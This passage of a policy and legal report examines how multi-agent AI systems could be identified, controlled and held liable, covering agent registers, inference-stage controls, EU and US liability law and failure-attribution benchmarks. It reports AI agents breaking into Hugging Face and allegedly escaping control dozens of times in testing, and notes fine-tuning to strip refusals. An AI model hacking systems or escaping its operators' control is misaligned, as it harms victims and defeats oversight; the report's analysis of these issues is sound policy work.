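Identifiers tied to owners would also make it harder for one person to pose as many independent participants. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, an average of almost 90 agents each. Someone with 90 agents can have 89 of them praise the other one, but a reputation system with access to ownership data can count all that praise as one opinion. This method fails if an operator borrows or steals other people's identities.

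Withdrawing an identifier is an unsolved problem. Reid and colleagues point out that without a central service that everybody consults, nobody can reliably announce that a credential is no longer valid. Designers usually make credentials expire quickly instead, but this works badly for agents that run for months.

#### What older registers show

Companies join a register when others refuse to deal with anyone who isn't in it. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators created the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for companies that take part in financial markets. Since 2018, EU investment firms have had to obtain a corporate client's code before carrying out trades that they must report, so companies that want to trade get one. Payment companies and marketplaces could similarly refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Some of the technology for this already exists. In January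 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets a shop, its bank and the buyer's bank see that an agent made a purchase.

A register of agents could record owners' names without making them public. Until the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, anyone could look up the names and addresses of many owners of internet domains. Most of those details are no longer public, and investigators have to request them. An agent register could work this way from the start, publishing a code for each agent and keeping its owner's name private.

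China has required certain online services to file their recommendation algorithms with its internet regulator since 2022. Each filing describes a service and the company behind it. This helps the regulator understand the product but would not identify a particular agent in a log.

#### Proposals in 2026

Estonia has proposed a register of AI agents. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported in October that the government's draft would let a person register a code that distinguishes them from an agent acting for them. A shared register would show authorities whom each agent acts for. The original plan also let companies register several agents each, but the government has limited the first stage to one agent per individual.

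Experts warned that the plan could create security risks and miss its goals. People with bad intentions can choose not to register, and a database that links people to the agents handling their money is an attractive target. The narrowed first stage would also leave out companies, and with them the agents with the most reach. Estonia's economy minister, Liina Vahtras, had argued for registration with companies in mind, as the title *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) suggests.

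In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June. 商傳媒's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that the Federal Trade Commission would set identity and security standards and accredit independent bodies to vet companies that supply agents. Every agent would have to be linked to the identity of its human operator, who could grant and withdraw its permissions. Online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have to let users choose at least one approved supplier. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* adds that Warner wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. The draft would create a list of trusted suppliers, which would help consumers more than it would help investigators find a hostile agent.

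After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a different approach. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that their bill would set new security standards for companies. *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would create national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. The standards would therefore work even if nobody had registered the intruding agent.

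The EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems will list products by their intended purpose, so a general assistant outside the high-risk class does not have to appear in it.

### Which controls already exist where models run?

Companies that run models could perform many of these duties with tools they already have. Of Ansari's twenty inference-stage mechanisms, six are for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. The fifteen that rely on products in commercial use include token counts for each request, customer accounts, output filters, rate limits, permissions for tools, sealed environments for running code, and the power to suspend a customer.

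Two of the other five could be ready in two or three years. One logs which parts of a model a request activates, and the other runs the model in protected hardware that can prove what it ran. Two more need years of research, and the fifth, monitoring the energy each request uses, exists only as an idea.

"In commercial use" means only that a large provider sells the underlying feature, even if nobody designed it to satisfy a regulator. For example, several companies report how their models scored in tests, but none supplies a cryptographic proof that the tests took place as described. The ratings also rest on one researcher's reading of four vendors' documents. A second person rated seven of the twenty and agreed on five, and the other two differed by one step.

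Ansari then assessed the twenty mechanisms against different adversaries. Thirteen are adequate against an unskilled user, six against a moderately capable one, and three against a user with a state's resources. Seventeen fail outright against a state that runs the models itself.

Nearly all of these mechanisms depend on the company that runs the model. A state can run a model on its own machines, where no outside provider counts tokens, filters answers or closes accounts. Protected hardware and signed records of tool calls keep some value because they rely on cryptographic keys that a state can't easily forge, though it might steal them or compromise the company that issues them. Rate limits still constrain a state that needs a commercial platform to work at scale.

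Less powerful adversaries can exploit a related weakness by fine-tuning a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning doesn't remove a separate filter, a spending limit or a sealed environment unless the adversary controls those too. The sixth company should therefore put its safeguards in the orchestrator, where they keep working whichever five models it uses. A law could require this, and it would work against careless firms and ordinary criminals, but foreign states are mostly beyond the reach of domestic regulation.

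### Who could carry the duties when nobody runs the network?

Tomašev and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by making agents trade inside controlled markets. Their safeguards form four layers:

1. **Market design** sets the rules of the place. Agents reach the outside world only through monitored gateways, a tamper-proof ledger records what they do, and automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity jumps. An agent that wants high-stakes work might have to deposit money, which it loses if it causes harm.
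2. **Agent standards** decide who gets in. Each agent has to resist manipulation, and overseers must be able to stop it.
3. **Monitoring** looks for trouble across the market, such as a cluster of agents that suddenly solves much harder problems together.
4. **Regulation** supplies legal responsibility, insurance and international rules.

The scheme describes in detail what a market owner should do, but its weakest part is its explanation of why operators would join. Strictly checked agents cost more and respond more slowly, so reckless ones can undercut them. Tomašev and colleagues answer that buyers must be able to see the difference and pay extra for safety. They also concede that a market is useful only if its agents can affect the real world, and every channel that lets them do so can also let harm out.

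Existing marketplaces could do much of this oversight without an elaborate new design. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires larger online marketplaces to collect traders' identities before letting them sell. Lawmakers could extend this duty to cover the operators of agents, and add joint testing, a shared log and the power to suspend an agent. Marketplaces are well placed to do this because they set the terms of entry and see both sides of each deal. However, these measures would not cover agents that meet on a marketplace and then continue elsewhere.

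Hosts (the cloud companies and websites that agents use) know who their customers are but usually not what the agents are doing. A duty to detect dangerous networks would push hosts to read everyone's traffic. Ansari compares regulators' monitoring of individual requests to communications surveillance, and thinks it unsettled whether existing privacy laws allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement needs. A narrower duty would require hosts to preserve records and suspend an account when an authority or another host reports a specific problem.

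A protocol body such as the Linux Foundation, which hosts the Agent2Agent project, publishes a standard but doesn't see the messages agents send with it. It also can't stop an agent or punish an operator. But the standard's writers can include fields in every message for the owner's identifier, the parent task and a stop signal. Nugteren assigns this work to Europe's official standards bodies. A regulator could then require operators to fill in the fields, and marketplaces could reject messages that leave them empty.

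Stopping a failure that spreads across several platforms would require action from all of these parties. Reid and colleagues observe that no standards body has brought them together, and that it is unclear whether a company would have legal protection if it halted other people's agents. Legislators could settle the legal question fairly easily by protecting companies that halt agents in good faith in response to a defined kind of alarm.

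#### Foreign agents and central control

A request to an agent may start in one country, go to a provider from a second, and run in a third country's data centre on chips from a fourth. No country can make everyone involved register. A country can still decide what unidentified agents may do on services within its borders, for instance by letting them read public pages but not make payments or change records. This would shut out some honest developers abroad unless countries recognised one another's identifiers. Some agents would also pose as people, and the puzzles that websites use to tell the two apart are becoming less reliable.

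For many governments, such rules still matter more than compute thresholds. Ansari notes that much of the world has no large training centres to regulate, so those countries have real leverage only when AI systems are run.

Central registers and markets could themselves be captured, which Tomašev and colleagues count among the problems that regulators must solve. Whoever controls a register could lock out a competitor's agents, and a government could use it to switch off its critics' agents. An outsider could also break in. In 2011 an intruder entered the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites, and created false ones for Google and others. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

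Using many issuers avoids a single point of control, but browsers at that time accepted certificates from many companies, so the least secure one put every user at risk. Public logs of every certificate now make false ones easier to spot, and since 2018 Google's Chrome has rejected new certificates that don't appear in them. Agent registers could use similar logs. The body that issues identifiers could also be separate from the one that can halt agents, and operators could have a quick appeal to a court.

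Some agents would escape all of these measures. An operator can run a downloaded model on its own computers, avoid marketplaces, give the agent no identifier and let it exchange services with other agents without using money. The operator would still owe any duties the law imposes for its own agent, but an investigator would have to identify the operator to enforce them.

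## Who is liable when a system of many parties' models causes harm?

Liability law determines who must pay after harm occurs. It doesn't depend on training compute, so it can apply to the five models even if they fall below a regulatory threshold. In the European Union, from 9 December 2026, a company that sells an orchestrator to consumers will have to pay for injuries the orchestrator causes, even if nobody can tell which model failed. This EU law excludes financial losses and nearly all harm to businesses, and it helps victims much less when agents from several operators interact by chance. In the United States, a victim usually has to show that a company was careless or that a safer design was available.

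### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they had taken care. The new directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, correcting the original text's "after 9 December". Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 law, which never mentioned software.

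Under the new Directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The sixth company in the five-model example is therefore the manufacturer of its orchestrator. The five models are components, because the term covers any item or connected digital service a manufacturer builds into its product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, whether it can learn after it goes on sale, and how it may be affected by other products likely to be used with it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

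Several companies can owe compensation for the same injury:

- The manufacturer of the finished product answers for the whole product, including defective components that it built in or agreed to.
- The maker of a component answers if the component was itself defective and made the product defective.
- A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then markets it, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

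If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU. Liability is joint and several, so the victim can demand the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to settle their shares. A contract between the companies can't reduce what the victim receives.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software within their control, including updates they have agreed to let a supplier make. So if one of the five developers updates its model and the new version is dangerous, the sixth company remains liable.

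#### Evidence and defences

The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Under the recitals, missing logs count as such a breach where the law requires logs, so an orchestrator that the AI Act classes as high-risk will have another reason to keep them.

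When a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Two defences matter most for combined models. A component maker isn't liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product. Any company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may withdraw this defence for some products.

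#### What the Directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. It covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files such as family photographs. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. A job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI recruitment agent therefore has no claim, and neither does a company whose systems an agent has broken into.

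Financial loss may be the most common harm from agents that shop and trade. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear an AI agent's losses. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable even without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money.

The Directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the sixth company builds such a model into its product, that company, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. Liability is less clear when a for-profit company gives away an open-weight model, because the Directive covers products that a business supplies free of charge.

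A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped with some of these harms. It covered claims based on fault, including discrimination claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a chain of companies.

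Lawmakers disagree about trying again on AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported the split in October in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* and quoted a Green member who argued for new rules: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

For now, victims of the excluded harms depend on national law, which can be strict with companies. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the argument that users could check them. That court would probably not let a company that merges five models' answers into one text blame its suppliers. But this was one ruling about one product, and it concerned published statements, not an agent's actions.

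### American law and the California suit

In the United States, these cases are decided mostly under state law. To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that harm of that general kind was foreseeable. Product liability doesn't formally require carelessness, but courts in many states judge a dangerous design by asking whether a reasonable safer one was available, which is similar to the test for negligence. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI.

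Under American law, the maker of a sound component isn't normally liable for a danger that arises from how another firm combined it with other parts, unless the maker took a substantial part in the integration. The five developers probably don't meet that test by selling access to their models on standard terms, but a developer that helped the sixth company tune its orchestrator might.

#### What agency law adds

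Agency law governs people who act for others, such as employees, brokers and lawyers. An employer is liable for injuries an employee causes while doing their job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense, and American law has generally treated a program as a tool of whoever uses it.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law to analyze the problems AI agents raise. An agent may have information its user lacks, exceed its authority, serve somebody else's interests, or delegate work to other agents. In ordinary agency law, an employer who lets an agent appoint a sub-agent is usually responsible for the sub-agent too. By analogy, the sixth company would be responsible for every model its orchestrator calls.

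The analogy is less helpful for deciding who the employer is. The sixth company built the orchestrator, but a customer gave it the task and benefits from the result, so a court could treat either one as the employer. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies will work, because people may be unable to monitor large numbers of agents that act very quickly and in surprising ways.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

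California's suit over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may show how much a company must foresee. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for experiments, tested them in a flawed environment and missed earlier signs of escape. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

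If a court accepts this argument, companies will find it harder to claim that a harm was unforeseeable. A company that knows its agents sometimes act destructively could be liable even if it did not foresee the particular act. The same would apply to the sixth company if it knew that combined models sometimes misbehave. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may reason this way and treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

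OpenAI told reporters that California's suit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This reply could help OpenAI argue that it took as much care as its rivals, but in making it, OpenAI also concedes that the danger was well known.

The case will settle less about liability than its subject suggests. California is suing for public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026) and under its unfair competition law. The complaint doesn't cite negligence or product liability, and the state is seeking court orders and civil penalties rather than damages for Hugging Face. OpenAI also both built the models and ran the agents, so the court won't have to divide responsibility among several companies.

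Florida's suit against OpenAI tests product law more directly. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state sued in June on claims including negligence and strict liability. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. The suit is about ChatGPT, so it too involves one company's product.

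### Can anyone prove which agent was at fault?

When six companies dispute liability, someone has to work out what went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can do this. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures. The decisive step is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. This resembles the legal "but for" test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act.

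They then had GPT-4o read each log all at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The table averages each method's results across automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Found the responsible agent | Found the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
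| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Nugteren quotes the two best scores together, but no single method achieved both. The methods were barely better than guessing at finding the step, and on the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, their accuracy fell almost to zero.

Newer methods do much better. The method in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces the error back along those links. With the best of three models, it named the right agent in 72.3 per cent of the same 184 failures and the right step in 52.7 per cent. On part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it reached 85.4 and 80.3 per cent.

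The newer scores are less useful for the hardest legal cases. *ReCast* (2026) describes how Who&When Pro's developers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed. Every failure in the benchmark therefore has one agent at fault. A method could score 100 per cent without being tested on a case in which every agent behaved reasonably and the harm came from the combination of their actions.

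Real failures often have no single cause. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled 289 logs and disagreed about which step had caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might blame an agent for not searching the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code. In court, each company could hire an expert whose view suited it.

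American civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a method that is right 72 per cent of the time on a benchmark might have some value as evidence. But that average isn't the probability that the method is right in a particular case. These methods also need complete logs, which a single company may not have.

Under the EU Directive, a person injured by the orchestrator can avoid most of this difficulty by suing the sixth company over the product as a whole, without mentioning the models. The sixth company then has to find the cause to recover any of the money it paid.

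### The five-model example in a house

Suppose the sixth company starts selling its orchestrator to households in January 2027. The orchestrator controls the vents, the alarms and a gas heater that needs fresh air to burn safely. One night a resident suffers carbon monoxide poisoning. This could have happened in three ways.

**The orchestrator gave a bad instruction.** It told one model to close every vent and didn't mention that the heater was on. Under EU law the sixth company is liable. The model did what it was asked, so its developer probably isn't liable, although a victim could argue that a safe model would have checked the heater first. The result should be the same under American law, because closing the vents around a burning gas heater is obviously dangerous and a safer design would have been easy.

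**One model was defective.** The model misread the sensor and reported 20 parts per million of carbon monoxide when the air contained 200. In the EU, the resident can claim full compensation from the sixth company or from the model's developer. In the United States, the resident could sue both if the court accepted that the model was a product or that the developer had been careless.

If the sixth company pays, it can try to recover the money from the developer, but it has to show which of the five models failed. Its contract may also cap what the developer owes it, since the Directive protects only the victim from such terms. Under an exception for small software firms, a manufacturer can agree not to seek repayment from one whose component failed. This helps small firms as suppliers, but in the five-model example the small firm is more likely to be the integrator, so the exception doesn't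 protect it.

One model closed the vents because smoke was drifting in from a neighbour's bonfire. Another lit the heater because the room was getting cold. A third held back alerts until morning because the resident had asked for quiet and no alert was urgent when it checked. No part was defective and each action was reasonable, but together the actions poisoned the resident.

Under the EU Directive, the sixth company is liable in this version and the five developers aren't. The product as a whole lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect, so it was defective even though none of its components was. The company's best defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect, but testing the vents and the heater together would have revealed it. That defence would be stronger for a failure that appeared only after a thousand agents had interacted for months.

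An American victim would have to show that a reasonable company would have run that test or chosen a safer design. The component rule would probably protect the developers.

| What went wrong | EU, for an injured consumer | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction | The sixth company pays | The sixth company probably pays |
| Defective model | The sixth company and that model's developer are jointly liable | Either may pay, if the victim proves a defect or carelessness |
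| Harmful combination | The sixth company pays unless nobody could have discovered the defect | The sixth company pays only if the victim shows that it should have foreseen and prevented the danger |

In the harmful-combination version, the resident has only one company to sue. If that company is bankrupt, the resident may get nothing.

The resident's position is even weaker without a sixth company. Suppose the household bought a heating agent, an air-quality agent and an alarm agent from three firms, and the agents communicated over the home network. EU courts consider the foreseeable effects of products that people use together, so a court could find one or more of the agents defective for failing to allow for the others. But a manufacturer doesn't become responsible for another firm's product just by making a connection technically possible. The resident would need separate evidence against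 each firm.

On the open internet, even the firms involved may be unknown. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers platforms such as Moltbook, where an agent may pick up strategies from thousands of others. If the agent then causes harm, its conduct may not be traceable to any one person's choices.

### Who should pay when no part was defective?

The Directive already mostly settles who is liable to injured consumers in the EU. The proposals below matter for the harms it excludes, for American victims, and for networks that nobody assembled.

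#### Strict liability for the orchestrator

Lawmakers could extend the Directive's approach by making whoever runs an orchestrator pay for all the harm it causes, including financial loss and harm to businesses. The best argument for this is that the operator chose the models, wrote the software that connects them and can test the whole system, and nobody else can do all three.

Negligence law also leaves victims with the cost of risks that aren't worth removing. Suppose a test costs €3 million and would prevent an expected €2 million of harm. A reasonable company would skip the test, so skipping it isn't negligent, and the victims bear the €2 million. Under strict liability the company would still skip the test, but it would pay the €2 million and have to include that in its price. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable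 care can't remove the risk from agents.

Politicians have proposed versions of this. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other damage. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several American senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models.

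The main objection is that the operator would pay for the behaviour of models it can't inspect. A large technology company could absorb an occasional award of €10 million, but a small integrator would close. Small firms might leave the market or put each product in a separate company with no assets, which would leave victims no better off. A cap like the European Parliament's would reduce this problem, but victims couldn't recover losses above the cap from the operator.

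The rule would not cover networks without an orchestrator. It might encourage them, because a company could publish a protocol, let its customers connect the agents and argue that it orchestrated nothing.

#### Shared liability

Lawmakers could instead make the five developers and the sixth company pay together. The developers are likely to be richer than the sixth company, so a victim would have a better chance of collecting. The developers would also have a reason to test their models alongside others and to warn integrators about weaknesses.

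Courts have sometimes divided damages among defendants without knowing which of them caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy couldn't identify which manufacturer had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. *Acting with AI* (2026) starts from another American doctrine, under which people who act on a common plan, or who substantially assist someone else's wrongdoing, are liable for the result. The paper argues that logs of the exchanges between people and agents could show when there was a common plan or substantial assistance.

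Neither precedent fits the version in which only the combination of models is harmful. The DES manufacturers had all sold the same dangerous drug, and concerted action requires a shared plan or helping someone commit a wrong. In this case, the five developers sold sound models and never agreed on anything. Lawmakers would have to create a new duty and choose how to divide it among the developers. If the developers paid in proportion to the text their models produced, a developer whose model wrote 60 per cent of it would bear most of the cost, even if all of that model's text was harmless.

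Developers would probably protect themselves by refusing small customers or making them promise to reimburse any damages awarded against the developers. Much of the burden would then return to the integrator.

Unlike strict liability for the orchestrator, shared liability could reach the operators of agents that met by chance. But it would require a list of participants, and it could make the owner of an agent that answered one question liable for a stranger's attack. Exempting minor participants would reduce this unfairness, but it would again require establishing what each agent did.

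#### Treating the collective like a firm

Under existing law, when a company's departments each act reasonably but together produce a dangerous product, the victim can sue the company without identifying a responsible employee. Lawmakers could treat an agent network the same way, as a single body that can be sued and owe money. This approach is well suited to harm that the network's members cause only in combination.

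American courts have applied similar reasoning to groups without managers. In 2022 a federal regulator sued Ooki DAO, an online trading organisation whose members governed it by voting with digital tokens. A judge accepted that it could be sued as an association and in 2023 ordered it to pay a penalty of about $640,000. In 2024 another judge let a case proceed on the theory that large investors in a similar organisation, Lido DAO, were partners and so personally liable for its debts.

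Unlike a token-based organisation, a network of agents that forms by chance has no treasury, membership or votes. A plaintiff who won a judgment against such a network would have no assets to collect from. Making the operators pay as partners instead would be a form of shared liability.

Giving a network legal personality could also shield the people behind it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because it would let manufacturers avoid liability. The proposal would make little difference to a small integrator such as the sixth company, which victims can already sue.

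#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance has to accompany one of the other rules because it doesn't decide who is liable. The best argument for it is that the victim gets paid even if the liable company is bankrupt. The main weakness of relying on the sixth company alone is that it may be unable to pay. Insurers also have a reason to inspect what they cover, and could charge less for an orchestrator with good logs and joint tests.

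The main objection is that insurers would struggle to set a price, because they have little record of losses from agents and the losses may all arrive at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 integrators, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a €1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about ten a year and rarely more than twenty. If all 1,000 use the same model and one flaw in it triggers every claim, the average cost is still €10 million a year, but the insurer needs €1 billion available in the year when it happens. A large part of the premium would pay for holding that reserve.

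A small integrator would therefore pay more for insurance than its own record justified, and if no insurer would cover it, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. Premiums would still be easier for a small firm to plan for than a single damages award larger than everything it owned. Lawmakers could require insurance only for orchestrators that can act on other people's property or systems, so a firm selling a translation tool wouldn't need a policy.

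Car insurance offers a model for compensating victims when a network has no orchestrator. EU countries require drivers to have insurance, and each has a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. A similar fund, paid for by registered operators of agents, could compensate victims when nobody can trace the agent responsible. The new Directive already lets countries set up compensation schemes for defective products where no liable company can pay, preferably without public money.

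The fund would make honest operators pay for harm done by those who never registered, as insured drivers pay for harm done by uninsured ones. It would also do little to deter an operator whom nobody can find.
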